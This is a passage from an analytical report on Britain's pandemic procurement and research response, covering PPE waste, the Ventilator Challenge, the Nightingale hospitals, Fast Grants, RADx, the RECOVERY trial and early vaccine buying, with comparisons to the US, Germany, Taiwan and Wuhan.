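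British buyers made the effect worse by placing duplicate orders, because they did not trust any one supplier to deliver. Other countries did the same, so manufacturers received orders for far more than buyers needed. By June, modelling showed that the Cell was on course to buy far too much, and at the end of the month the health department stopped looking for new suppliers.

### What the £10 billion includes

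Hallett's figure for waste is based on the £9.9 billion of unused PPE that the UK government wrote off. A write-off covers loss of value from any cause, so it combines several kinds of failure.

Poor quality explains only part of the loss. The health department judged 3.86 billion items unfit to pass on, about a tenth of what it and Supply Chain Coordination Ltd had bought, and estimated that £2.6 billion was at risk. Much of the rest of the loss came from usable equipment that nobody needed before it expired. In its accounts for 2020–21, the department wrote down its PPE by £8.7 billion and attributed £4.7 billion of that to lower market prices. More careful buyers could not have avoided the whole loss, because anyone who bought in April 2020 had to pay the prices at the time.

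The other governments of the United Kingdom lost much less. Scotland spent £446 million on PPE and wrote off about £8 million of healthcare equipment, including testing kits. Wales spent £385 million and wrote off about £12 million of PPE by April 2022. The UK government wrote off roughly 70% of what it spent. Hallett warns that differences in record-keeping make comparison difficult, but they are unlikely to account for a gap this large. A lack of live figures on hospital stocks cannot fully explain it either, since Scotland and Wales also lacked them. Both had simpler buying organisations that dealt directly with long-standing suppliers. Scotland also spent only about £80 per person, while the buyers for England spent nearly £245.

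Hallett considered it better to buy too much PPE than too little. That view is persuasive for March and April, when running out could have led to deaths and nobody knew which deliveries would arrive. It is less persuasive for later orders, because the Cell could track shipments from May. The UK Anti-Corruption Coalition said that most comparable European countries bought enough for about six months, while Britain in some cases bought more than five years' supply.

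### Bidding states, German masks and East Asian rationing

The United States also started with a depleted reserve. The federal government had distributed about 85 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) from its Strategic National Stockpile during the swine flu pandemic and had never fully replaced them. In March 2020 federal health officials estimated that the masks in stock would cover about 1% of the country's needs in a severe pandemic lasting a year.

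The federal government told states to find their own supplies while it was also buying, so governors bid against one another, hospitals and federal agencies. Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, compared it to being on eBay with every other state. Massachusetts lost an order of three million masks at the port of New York, and its governor then borrowed an American football team's plane to fetch about a million from China. Britain's rival buying teams had the same problem on a smaller scale. A single national buyer would have stopped Americans from driving up prices for each other, though it would not have increased the world's supply.

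To avoid sorting through offers, Germany's health ministry under Jens Spahn promised in late March 2020 to buy masks from any supplier that could deliver by the end of April, at a fixed price of €4.50 for each FFP2 mask, a European equivalent of the N95. Officials did not have to negotiate, but they had set no limit on quantity, and far more masks arrived than they had expected. The ministry refused to pay many suppliers, citing defects or late delivery, and dozens sued. According to the federal audit office, Germany bought about 5.8 billion masks in all for €5.9 billion and distributed fewer than two billion of them at home.

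A report by Margaretha Sudhof, whom a later health minister had appointed to investigate, revived the affair in 2025. She criticised Spahn for taking charge of the buying against his officials' advice. Spahn, by then leader of the governing conservatives in parliament, replied that he had acted in an emergency, when having too many masks was better than having too few. Opposition parties demanded a parliamentary inquiry. His defence is reasonable for paying a high price, but it does not explain why the ministry set no limit on how many masks it would buy. The ministry could have closed the offer once it had enough, without losing much speed.

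Taiwan rationed masks and increased production. It banned mask exports on 24 January 2020 and took control of domestic production a week later. From 6 February, each adult could buy two masks a week at a fixed low price by showing a health insurance card at a pharmacy. The government paid for new production lines, and engineers from machine-tool companies helped assemble them. Output rose from about two million masks a day to more than ten million by late March, and the ration rose with it. South Korea introduced a similar limit of two masks a week in March and assigned buying days by year of birth.

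Britain could not have copied all of this, because it had few mask factories to take over, and rationing the public would not have produced gowns for hospitals. But Taiwan's card system also gave the government the information that British buyers lacked. It recorded each sale, and the authorities published pharmacies' remaining stock online. Volunteer programmers used this data to make maps of where people could still find masks.

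## Spring 2020: ventilators and field hospitals built fast and little used

In March 2020 governments expected to run out of ventilators, hospital beds and protective equipment. A mechanical ventilator pushes oxygen into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone and is usually unconscious. At the start of the month NHS England, which runs the country's health service, estimated that it could need up to 90,000 beds with ventilators in a reasonable worst case. Hospitals could find at most about 7,400 machines, including some from ambulances and children's wards, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020).

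On 23 March health officials told Boris Johnson that London would need 7,488 critical care beds within two weeks. The city normally had about 800 and could reach only 3,642, even by stretching every hospital and adding private beds. Amanda Pritchard, then NHS England's chief operating officer, described the briefing in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. On 24 March Andrew Cuomo said that New York State, which had 53,000 hospital beds, might need 140,000, as well as 30,000 more ventilators.

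Demand was far lower than expected. Around the peak of admissions on 14 April, patients occupied 3,880 of the 6,818 ventilator beds operating in English hospitals. New York's hospitals never held more than about 19,000 COVID-19 patients at once.

### Britain's Ventilator Challenge

By 13 March, Britain's health department had bought all the ventilators its regular suppliers could provide. It kept buying abroad, while the Cabinet Office began the Ventilator Challenge, a separate effort to have 30,000 made in Britain by the end of April. On 16 March Johnson spoke to about 60 manufacturers, and the government appealed to the public for help. Hallett reports that some 5,300 offers had arrived by 8 May. Officials thought only 40 of the first 700 were worth following up.

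The Cabinet Office backed some teams that increased production of existing ventilators, adapting them where necessary, and others that designed new machines. Ramani Moonesinghe, a senior intensive care doctor, wrote the first specification in a day with her husband, an engineer. It called for a very basic machine that factories could produce quickly. By 10 April the specification had gone through four versions, and the later ones put more weight on features such as assisted breathing, so some teams were designing to requirements that kept changing.

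Approving a ventilator normally takes 18 to 24 months. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, cut this to weeks by joining the projects at the design stage and giving engineers feedback while tests were under way. It could also authorise "exceptional use" of machines that lacked the usual European safety mark. The Cabinet Office agreed to cover the reasonable costs of every team still under consideration, before anyone knew which machines would pass.

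All four ventilator designs that the British government finally ordered were based on existing ones. The largest order went to Penlon, a small British company that modified its anaesthesia machine and built it with Ford, McLaren, Siemens and Airbus. The group received a production contract on 26 March, 13 days after the programme began, and regulatory approval on 16 April. Dyson, the vacuum cleaner company, had engineers, factories and encouragement from ministers, but experts judged its new design less suitable for patients and the government did not buy it. Derek Hill, an engineer who advised some of the teams without pay, told the Science Media Centre (2020) it was unsurprising that scaling up existing designs had worked better than new designs from talented teams with no experience of ventilators.

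| Date (2020) | Estimated need or target | Mechanical ventilators available |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Up to 90,000 (England) | 7,400 at most (England) |
| Mid-April | 17,500 (England) | 10,900 (UK) |
| End of April | 18,000 (UK) | 11,500 (UK) |
| End of June | 30,000 (UK) | 24,000 (UK) |
| Early August | 30,000 (UK) | 30,000 (UK) |

By July the Ventilator Challenge had produced more than 15,000 machines, which would normally have taken about four and a half years. But it was too slow for the first wave. In the week of the April peak, only about 200 of its machines were ready, along with 400 that the health department had bought. If 17,500 patients had needed ventilators, as forecast, at least 6,600 would have gone without. These figures come from the National Audit Office.

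Parliament's Public Accounts Committee praised the effort but concluded that the government had lost a crucial month because it was unprepared and reacted slowly, according to Wired-Gov's *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response* (2020). Starting earlier would probably have helped patients in April more than speeding up the work any further once it had begun.

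Hospitals also received some unsuitable ventilators because the health department bought them in haste. It chose a cheap model meant mainly for moving patients, and the first ones arrived in late March. An intensive care consultant in Birmingham warned that using them could cause serious harm, including death. The department withdrew them on 19 April and recovered 70% of the price.

The two British programmes cost £569 million before tax. Hallett puts the country's total spending on ventilators at about £700 million, and value added tax could explain most of the difference. The Cabinet Office spent £113 million, about 41% of the cost of the Ventilator Challenge, on designs, parts and factory capacity for machines it did not buy. Even with that spending included, the Challenge's ventilators cost an average of £18,300, compared with £22,300 for those the health department bought, although the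 machines differed too much for a strict comparison.

By September hospitals had received only about 450 of the 15,200 machines from the Ventilator Challenge, Bloomberg's *U.K. Ventilators Cost 569 Million Pounds. Most Are in Storage* reported. Most of the others went into warehouses as a reserve.

### American carmakers and device firms

The US national stockpile held fewer than 20,000 ventilators when the pandemic began. On 27 March Donald Trump promised 100,000 more within 100 days. In April the federal health department ordered 30,000 from General Motors and Ventec, a small ventilator maker, for $489 million, and 50,000 from Ford and GE Healthcare for $336 million.

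Both partnerships used existing designs. General Motors and Ventec delivered their first machines to hospitals on 17 April, four weeks after announcing their partnership, and finished the order around the end of August. The number of patients in New York's hospitals had peaked around 12 April. Ford's ventilator was cheaper partly because it was simpler. It ran on gas pressure without electricity, and some doctors doubted that it could support badly damaged lungs for long.

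The health department had also tried to prepare by ordering 10,000 low-cost ventilators in 2019 from Philips, a Dutch company, for about $3,300 each, but none had arrived when the pandemic began. In April 2020 it agreed to pay Philips about $15,000 each for 43,000 similar machines. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives estimated that the government was overpaying by up to $500 million, and in August the department cancelled the rest of the order. An earlier contract could have supplied the machines sooner and for much less, but only if officials had made sure that Philips delivered on time.

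### Hospitals in exhibition halls

Johnson approved London's Nightingale hospital on 23 March. It opened in the ExCeL exhibition centre eleven days later, with plans for 500 beds at first and up to 4,000 if needed. Every patient was to be unconscious on a ventilator, so the builders could leave out most of the bathrooms an ordinary hospital needs. Rows of beds in an open hall let a few senior staff supervise many juniors. Barts Health, an existing hospital trust, ran the site under its own registration, so NHS England did not have to set up a new institution.

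The London Nightingale admitted 57 patients before it went on standby on 4 May. Setting it up had cost £57.4 million, or about £1 million for each patient. NHS England created six more Nightingales, in Birmingham, Manchester, Harrogate, Bristol, Sunderland and Exeter. Together, the seven cost £220 million to set up. In January 2021, the total including running and closing them was forecast to be £532 million. Birmingham's was the most expensive, at £66.4 million, and never admitted a patient. Harrogate, Bristol and Sunderland never admitted a COVID-19 patient, but Exeter treated 125 during the second wave.

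In the United States, the Army Corps of Engineers assessed over 1,000 sites for temporary hospitals. By mid-May 2020, the federal disaster agency had assigned it $1.8 billion of work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 Alternate Care Sites (ACSs)*. The Corps' commander, Todd Semonite, told reporters on 27 March that there was no way to solve the problem "with a complicated solution" (U.S. Department of Defense, 2020), so the Corps used standard designs to convert buildings that already had power, water and large open floors. To start sooner, it let some contractors begin work before agreeing on final terms. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Use of Undefinitized Contract* (2021) later examined this practice.

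An NPR analysis published by KPBS (2020) put the cost of these field hospitals at more than $660 million and found in May that most had treated no patients. New York City separately spent about $52 million on a hospital at a tennis centre in Queens, which treated 79 patients.

Wuhan's temporary hospitals were much busier. In January and February 2020 the city built two, Huoshenshan and Leishenshan, for seriously ill patients. It also turned stadiums and exhibition halls into 16 "Fangcang" shelter hospitals for people with mild or moderate illness.

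| Site | Time to build or convert | Beds | Patients treated | Patients per bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Nightingale | 11 days from approval | 500 at first | 57 | 0.1 |
| Javits Center, New York | 9 days | 1,900 | About 1,100 | 0.6 |
| Hospital ship Comfort, New York | Already built | 1,000 | 182 | 0.2 |
| Huoshenshan, Wuhan | About 10 days | 1,000 | About 3,000 | 3 |
| Leishenshan, Wuhan | About 2 weeks | 1,600 | About 2,000 | 1.3 |
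| 16 Fangcang hospitals, Wuhan | First three within days | 13,000 | About 12,000 | 0.9 |

Pritchard's statement gives the London figures, and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *USACE COVID-19 Response Efforts* gives the dates and bed numbers for the Javits Center, a convention centre in Manhattan. All these field hospitals opened quickly, so speed can't explain why only some filled up.

Wuhan opened its temporary hospitals when the ordinary ones were already turning sick people away. The Fangcang hospitals also kept infected people from passing the virus to their families, which was useful regardless of how many people needed intensive care. Their patients could mostly walk and feed themselves, so each nurse could look after many of them. The city made isolation compulsory, which helped fill the beds. Because the epidemic was concentrated in one province, China could send in more than 40,000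 medical workers from the others.

### Why so few patients came

In England and New York, the worst forecasts did not come true, largely because lockdowns and people's caution slowed the spread of the virus. Ordinary hospitals also made more room than expected by cancelling routine operations and turning other wards into intensive care units. Before the Birmingham Nightingale opened, hospitals in the Midlands could already expand to 1,545 ventilated beds, nearly enough for the region's forecast peak.

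Doctors changed their methods too. Early in the pandemic, many put patients on ventilators quickly, partly because they feared that oxygen masks would spread the virus around the ward. During the spring, they increasingly tried giving oxygen under pressure through a tight mask first, and turned patients onto their fronts to help them breathe. By July the NHS had 27,700 machines for the pressurised mask treatment, including up to 17,800 that the health department had bought since March. Doctors also learned that COVID-19 could damage several organs. The London Nightingale was designed for patients with only lung failure, so those who also needed dialysis had to be treated elsewhere.

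Trained staff were the hardest thing to supply. An intensive care nurse normally looks after one patient, but the BBC reported that some were caring for four, five or even six, and gave this strain as the main reason the Nightingales were little used. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report* found that the health service had come close to collapse, even though almost 3,000 ventilator beds were empty at the April peak. The Nightingales could not relieve the staff shortage because most of their clinical staff came from the hospitals they were meant to help. Pritchard acknowledged that this caused tension in London when those hospitals needed their staff back.

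Narrow admission rules kept out many of the remaining patients. The Comfort reached New York on 30 March to treat people without COVID-19, so that other hospitals could concentrate on the virus. But during the lockdown there were fewer accidents and no routine operations, and patients had to go to an ordinary hospital for tests before they could board. The ship had only about 20 patients several days after it arrived, and began accepting people with COVID-19 the following week. The Javits Center made the same change. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reports that Semonite at first doubted that engineers could control air pressure in such large halls well enough to make treating infectious patients there safe.

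### Waste or insurance?

Semonite defended the empty American sites as "insurance", the Congressional Research Service reports. Pritchard made much the same argument for the Nightingales, which NHS England had hoped never to need. Both were defending projects they had helped to run, but the argument is sound in principle. Fire insurance isn't a waste of money just because the house never burns down, but it is if the policy wouldn't have paid out after a fire.

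Suppose a field hospital costs £60 million and, if ordinary hospitals overflow, can treat 1,000 people who would otherwise die and save half of them. British officials use a value of roughly £2 million per life saved when they assess road safety schemes. At £2 million per life, the benefit is £1 billion, so the hospital is worth building if the chance of an overflow is above 6% (60 ÷ 1,000). If there are only enough nurses for 100 patients, the benefit falls to £100 million and the chance must be above 60%. If the nurses would have saved just as many people where they already worked, the hospital is not worth building, however likely an overflow is.

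In January 2021, during the second wave, English hospitals held more than 34,000 COVID-19 patients, well above the first peak. The London Nightingale, intended as reserve capacity, admitted none of them. It served instead as a vaccination centre, which was useful but did not require a hospital with piped oxygen.

Ventilators were better insurance because they are fairly cheap and keep for years. On the same assumptions, a machine costing £18,300 is worth buying if it has a 2% chance of treating one patient who would otherwise have gone without, provided someone can operate it. The first few thousand extra machines easily met that test in March, but the last few thousand probably did not. The government adopted its target of 30,000 on 15 April, when English hospitals were using fewer than 4,000. Even in January 2021, only about 4,000 COVID-19 patients across the United Kingdom were on ventilators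 at once.

Building the London Nightingale's first 500 beds was a reasonable decision on the evidence available on 23 March. Forecast demand was twice what London's hospitals could provide, cases were doubling every few days, and nobody yet knew how well a lockdown would work. It was also reasonable to order more of every proven ventilator and to pay for some new designs until one of the adapted machines had passed its tests.

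The case for fitting out the other Nightingales was weaker. By 24 March NHS England had cut its national forecast from 90,000 ventilated beds to 17,500. On 1 April it approved four more sites while noting that the current wave might not require them. The lockdown's effect on hospital admissions would be visible within about two weeks. NHS England could have secured the buildings and installed the oxygen supply, which took longest to arrange, and put off the rest of the work until it had the admissions figures. Before paying for the beds, it could also have asked each region to name the staff who would run its site.

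When the Omicron variant threatened another surge in late 2021, NHS England planned eight smaller "surge hubs" and put them in the grounds of existing hospitals, where patients would be close to specialist staff and equipment.

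## Spring 2020 to 2021: paying for urgent research and running drug trials

During the first peak, hospitals could give COVID-19 patients oxygen and put them on ventilators, but doctors knew of no drug that reduced deaths. Hospital pharmacies already stocked many candidate drugs that companies had developed for other diseases. To find out which ones worked, researchers needed money and trials with thousands of patients.

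One British trial went from a first draft to its first patient in 13 days, and within three months it had found that a cheap steroid saved lives. In the United States, the NIH took an average of five months to award COVID-19 grants, although a separate NIH programme moved much faster.

### Where the months go in an ordinary grant

A scientist who wants money from the NIH, the world's largest funder of biomedical research, usually starts with a funding announcement, which describes what the agency will pay for. The scientist writes a long proposal, and the university checks and submits it. A panel of outside scientists scores the proposal and meets to discuss the stronger ones. An advisory council then reviews the panel's work, and managers decide what they can afford. Panels and councils generally meet three times a year, so a proposal spends much of its time waiting for the next meeting.

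*Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* puts the time from submission to funding at 9 to 11 months. If the NIH turns a proposal down and the scientist revises it, the whole process can take two years. Studies involving patients also need approval from an ethics committee.

Having many reviewers makes it harder for a funder to favour friends or pay for weak work, and the delay does little harm if the question will still matter next year. Funders also knew how to go faster. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, Canada's health research agency received 18 proposals within two weeks of announcing a call and approved four within 10 days of submission.

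### Fast Grants

In March 2020, American virologists were waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing federal grants on the new virus. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen decided during a five-minute call to fund some of this research themselves, Fortune (2023) reported. They ran Fast Grants with Patrick Hsu, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Applications opened on 7 April, about ten days after the founders had the idea. Their own account, a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), and the rules in Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* explain the procedure:

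1. A scientist who ran a laboratory and was already working on COVID-19 filled in a form that took less than 30 minutes, asking for between $10,000 and $500,000.
2. A panel of 20 reviewers, mostly early in their careers, assessed the proposals. At least three of them read each one that won funding, but one or two strong supporters were enough.
3. The scientist had a decision within 48 hours, and the money followed as soon as the university could receive it.
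4. For six months the scientist sent a monthly update, which could be a single paragraph, and had to post any resulting paper online when submitting it to a journal.

The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 in the first week. During 2020 they raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, funding about 4% of the 6,000 or so applications. They estimate that each reviewer worked 20 to 40 hours in total, which comes to four to eight minutes per application.

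Reviewers may need only a few minutes to recognise an obviously useful project from a capable laboratory, but such quick reviews probably favour scientists whose names they already know. A large share of the grants went to the top 20 universities, although the reviewers did not formally score reputation. The founders had expected scientists at those universities to have plenty of money already. Hsu's own laboratory is listed as a recipient, a potential conflict of interest that a public funder would have to handle under formal rules. For the second round, in July, the founders allowed 14 days for a decision because the most obvious projects were under way and the rest needed closer reading.

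The grants helped a Yale team show that saliva could replace nose swabs in testing, at a time when swabs were scarce. They also paid for laboratories to track new variants.

When the founders surveyed recipients, 64% said that their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said that it had sped up their work by a few months. These answers are weak evidence, because recipients have reason to be grateful and few scientists know what other money they would have found. The founders concede that most of the projects might have been funded eventually. They guess that the grants brought some important work forward by about six months but did not affect the vaccine timetable. A better test would be to count how many of the applicants who narrowly missed out did the work anyway.

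### RADx: a fast channel inside the NIH

On 20 April 2020 two US senators, Lamar Alexander and Roy Blunt, proposed a "shark tank" for COVID-19 tests, named after a television show in which inventors pitch to investors. Four days later, the law that refilled the Paycheck Protection Program also funded new tests. The NIH launched its programme, Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics (RADx), on 29 April with $1.5 billion, according to MassDevice's *NIH puts $249M into new COVID-19 tests*.

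RADx spent a little on many ideas before spending heavily on a few. The NIH put about 100 of the best proposals through a week of intense questioning. Thirty-one moved on to four to six weeks of laboratory checks, and on 31 July the agency chose the first seven tests for mass production, at a cost of $249 million, or about $36 million per test. Giving that much to each of the 100 proposals would have cost $3.6 billion, more than twice the programme's budget.

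RADx paid companies in instalments as they reached agreed milestones, so the NIH could stop paying for a test that failed. Companies with more advanced tests could skip the early stages. Unlike an ordinary grant, which pays for a plan of research, RADx paid for progress towards a product and let the company choose the technology. Written Description (2020), a blog on innovation policy, notes that the first seven winners included small firms as well as Quidel, which was worth $11 billion.

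The selection panels included business and regulatory experts as well as scientists. VentureWell, an outside organisation that supports inventors, helped manage the NIH programme. The American Hospital Association reported that RADx expanded an existing network of university centres that helped inventors develop bedside tests.

The programme was fast for a federal agency but slower than its sponsors had hoped. GovCIO Media's *NIH Launches Competition to Accelerate COVID-19 Testing* reported that it initially aimed for tens of millions of tests by August, but the NIH picked its first seven winners only on 31 July. NIH's *RADx Tech White Paper* (2024) says that the quickest projects completed the whole process in six months, and that the programme created capacity for over 7.8 billion tests and test products during the pandemic. VentureWell's *RADx® Programs* claims more than seven billion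 home tests and over 50 FDA-approved tests, a total that includes later work on other diseases.

Both organisations were describing their own programme, and the capacity they reported may differ from the number of tests people used. A company as large as Quidel might also have expanded production without federal help. Even so, the ordinary grant system was badly suited to delivering a cheap home test.

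### How long ordinary NIH awards took

*NIH funding of COVID-19 research in 2020* (Balaguru, Dun and colleagues, 2022) identified 1,108 NIH grants for COVID-19 research in 2020. The agency made only six of these awards in the first three months and 240 in the first half of the year. For the 266 grants that the researchers could match to a funding announcement, the wait from announcement to award averaged 151 days and ranged from 43 to 295.

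The researchers also drew a random sample of 20 grants from 2018 and 2019, which had taken 606 days on average, about four times as long as the NIH's 151 days in the pandemic. That comparison is unreliable because NIH announcements often stay open for years, so the 606 days include time before some scientists had applied. Funding usually takes 9 to 11 months from submission, about twice as long as the 151 days.

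| Scheme | What the time covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, first round | Application to decision | 48 hours | Fast Grants |
| Canada's SARS call, 2003 | Submission to approval | 10 days | *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* |
| Fast Grants, second round | Application to decision | 14 days at most | Fast Grants |
| RADx | Launch to first seven production awards | 93 days | NIH |
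| NIH COVID-19 grants, 2020 | Announcement to award | 151 days on average | Balaguru and colleagues |
| Ordinary NIH grants | Submission to funding | 9 to 11 months | *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* |

The NIH spent $2.2 billion on COVID-19 research in 2020, and 91% of it came from special funds that Congress had voted. The remaining $200 million or so came from the agency's regular sources and made up less than half a percent of a $45.3 billion budget. Balaguru and colleagues found just two grants on whether face masks worked and two on transmission in schools, although governments were closing schools and arguing about masks that year. They read only the abstracts, so they may have missed relevant work inside larger projects.

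Fast Grants was too small to replace this system. By the end of 2021 the NIH had awarded $4.2 billion for COVID-19 research, according to *Analysis of National Institutes of Health Funding for the COVID-19 Pandemic*. That was more than 80 times what Fast Grants raised. The private money was most useful in April and May 2020, before most of the public money arrived.

Britain's public funders moved faster than the NIH. In *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding*, Chinnery, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a rolling call for proposals with a 10-day target for decisions. It drew about 650 applications and led to 52 awards worth around £46 million, though the pace strained staff.

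The NIH was much slower with long COVID, the symptoms that persist for months after an infection. Congress gave it $1.15 billion for this research in December 2020, but the programme, called RECOVER, did not begin enrolling patients in its first drug trials until the end of July 2023, about 31 months later. It had put observational studies first because doctors did not agree on how to define long COVID or measure recovery, whereas researchers running a trial in hospital patients can simply count deaths. But the NIH could have tested a few existing drugs against common symptoms while the larger studies continued, and patients had good reason to object that it did not.

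### Thirteen days to the first patient

Britain's main drug trial, RECOVERY (Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy), had no connection with the American programme. Peter Horby and Martin Landray led it at the University of Oxford. In his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby* (2024), Horby recalls that he first applied for money to run a trial in China.

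| Date (2020) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February | British public funders invite proposals |
| 13 February | Deadline for drug research |
| 5 March | Funders agree to pay, and ask Horby to consider moving the trial to Britain or the EU |
| 6 March | Landray completes a first draft of the new protocol |
| 10 March | England's chief medical officer endorses the plan |
| 14 March | Funders confirm a grant of £2.1 million |
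| 19 March | First patient joins |
| 16 June | Researchers announce the dexamethasone result |

The funders confirmed the grant 39 days after their invitation. The researchers began designing the trial before the money arrived, and they sought approvals and contracts at the same time.

The design made little work for hospital staff, who filled in short electronic forms while the researchers took much of the remaining information from National Health Service (NHS) records and death registers. Each patient who agreed to take part was randomly assigned to the hospital's usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several drugs. Because the drugs shared a comparison group, the trial needed fewer patients than separate trials would have, and the researchers could drop or add drugs without starting again. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days.

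The trial recruited 10,000 patients in two months. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that 11,303 people had joined by 8 June, including 6,425 in the comparison of dexamethasone with usual care. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid long used against inflammation, reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among others who needed oxygen, but did not benefit patients who did not need oxygen. Hospitals began giving it to patients within hours of the results being announced, according to the RECOVERY trial. NHS England estimated that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in the United Kingdom and a million worldwide by March 2021.

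Horby credits national institutions that existed before the pandemic, including the NHS, its data systems, a paid network of research nurses, and nationwide ethical and regulatory approvals. Officials gave the trial top priority, which kept weaker studies from competing for the same patients.

After the 2009 flu pandemic, Britain's health research institute had also commissioned eight "hibernated" studies, trials that researchers designed and then left ready for the next outbreak. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that one of them informed RECOVERY. Horby says RECOVERY's protocol was essentially new, though it borrowed heavily from large, simple trials that Oxford had run before.

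RECOVERY's leaders, like the officials buying protective equipment, soon had far more suggestions than they could assess. From June 2020 an independent panel assessed them instead. Anyone could propose a drug through a single website, and the panel recommended 30 of the 336 nominations it received between September 2020 and July 2021. The trial leaders and the chief medical officer still made the final choice.

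### Many trials, few answers

Most drug trials elsewhere were too small to be useful. Suppose 25% of patients die with usual care and a drug lowers this to 20%, an improvement that would save many thousands of lives. A trial needs about 2,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 patients, a common target for COVID-19 drug trials, the chance is below 10%. The researchers would expect 12 or 13 deaths with usual care and 10 with the drug, a gap that often arises by luck.

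Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA reported in 2021 that only about 5% of the treatment groups in COVID-19 drug trials were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer.

The United States had more patients than Britain but no national health service to enrol them. Hospitals often had to negotiate their own contracts and satisfy their own ethics boards. The founders of Fast Grants paid for several drug trials and found that very few took place, mostly because university committees were slow to approve them. By their count, American researchers had completed trials of just 10 drugs against COVID-19 more than a year into the pandemic.

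Ethics review can be much faster than it usually is. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* found that Dutch committees and researchers took a median of 10.5 days to get from a complete application to a decision on a COVID-19 study, compared with 98 days for ordinary research a year earlier.

The NIH did organise larger trials with shared protocols. In mid-April 2020, it and its partners set up a working group that hoped to launch at least three such trials within four to five months. RECOVERY announced its dexamethasone result before that period ended.

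American doctors also gave patients unproven treatments outside trials, so nobody learned much from the results. Horby points to convalescent plasma, which comes from the blood of people who have recovered. More than 100,000 Americans received it outside a randomised trial. RECOVERY randomly assigned 11,558 patients and found that the plasma did not help them.

Drug trials assign patients at random because, when doctors choose who gets a drug, those patients may differ from the rest in age or health, and comparing the two groups can make a useless drug look effective. Some people argued at the time that any hospital patient in danger should get a promising drug at once, with doctors tracking the results. But random assignment denied patients very little, since nobody knew which drugs would help. Of the first 14 COVID-19 treatments for which Horby lists clear results, ten had no benefit.

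Horby goes further and wants Britain to lobby against emergency authorisation of unproven treatments and vaccines wherever a trial is feasible. His case is strong for drugs such as hydroxychloroquine but much weaker for the COVID-19 vaccines, which had been through large trials.

### What the shortcuts cost, and what lasted

RECOVERY gave up some detail to gain speed. Patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, which can bias judgements about symptoms but has little effect on a count of deaths. The trial enrolled about 10% of the COVID-19 patients in British hospitals, and women made up 37% of participants but 45% of the patients it was meant to represent. The medicines regulator inspected the trial in March 2021. Horby, who was himself under inspection, complained that the inspectors applied guidance too rigidly and burdened a busy team.

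The same trial became much slower once the sense of emergency faded. On 12 October 2021 its leaders began asking the health department to let them test molnupiravir, a new antiviral pill. The government had disbanded the panel that recommended drugs and had to reconvene it. The department then refused to supply the pills and agreed only after the trial leaders appealed to the chief medical officer. The first patient joined on 24 January 2022, 104 days after the first request. Only 923 people took part, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

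Britain has since stood down most of the research platforms it built. The public funders asked RECOVERY to return its unspent money, although Horby and Landray had proposed using it to keep the trial running and study influenza. Horby accepts that the country cannot maintain every pandemic trial indefinitely, but RECOVERY cost several hundred pounds per patient instead of the usual thousands, and keeping it would have been a cheap way to prepare for another pandemic. In April 2026 Hallett called for pandemic planning to include rapid research funding and faster approval of trials. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* also include commissioning more hibernated studies, which are prepared in advance and activated when an outbreak begins.

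In the United States, RADx outlasted the emergency, and the NIH has used the program's methods to develop a rapid hepatitis C test and a more accessible mpox test. Fast Grants stopped taking applications when demand exceeded its funds.

RECOVERY has continued with private funding. Flu Lab, an organisation that funds influenza research, now pays for it to test treatments for flu and pneumonia, and more than 3,500 patients have joined.

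## May 2020 to mid-2021: how Britain, the United States and the European Union bought vaccines

At first no company could make enough vaccine for everyone, so a country could not count on getting doses even if a trial succeeded. From spring 2020 governments signed advance purchase agreements, which were contracts to buy doses before any regulator had authorised the vaccine. Buyers often paid part of the price up front and could lose that money if the vaccine failed. Britain, the United States and the European Union all bought this way, and each ordered several doses per resident. The EU still vaccinated its people more slowly than the other two in the first half of 2021, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022).

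### Kate Bingham's conditions

The British government set up its Vaccine Taskforce in the business department on 26 March 2020, because responsibility for vaccines was scattered across Whitehall. Its first members were civil servants who knew little about the drug industry. They gave the job of assessing vaccines to a management consultancy that had no specialist knowledge of them either.

On 5 May Matt Hancock offered the chair to Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had invested in new drugs for 30 years. Bingham (2024), in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, lists the conditions on which she accepted the next day:

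- a clear mandate and a direct reporting line to the prime minister
- a base in the business department, with rapid decisions
- a dedicated budget
- a term of six months
- her approval of all communications in advance

Bingham's appointment letter largely granted them. The post was unpaid, and nobody else could apply for it. She had been at university with Boris Johnson, and her husband was a Treasury minister. Her firm had also done business with Pfizer, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and GSK, and the taskforce later negotiated with all four.

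Ministers relied on personal connections when they appointed Bingham, as they did in the High Priority Lane for protective equipment, but with more safeguards. Officials examined her interests before she started, she gave up two outside roles, and her firm agreed not to invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies while she was in post. Ministers chose her in large part for her contacts. For example, she could ring a senior executive at BioNTech because she had backed his previous company.

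Bingham and her deputy, Clive Dix, recruited people from industry to judge the science, the trials and the factories. Nick Elliott, who came from the Ministry of Defence, built the civil service team, which handled contracts, project management and the paperwork that government spending requires. Eleven people from both teams formed a steering group that met three mornings a week. More than 150 people worked for the taskforce by the end of the year.

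### Four ministers in one meeting

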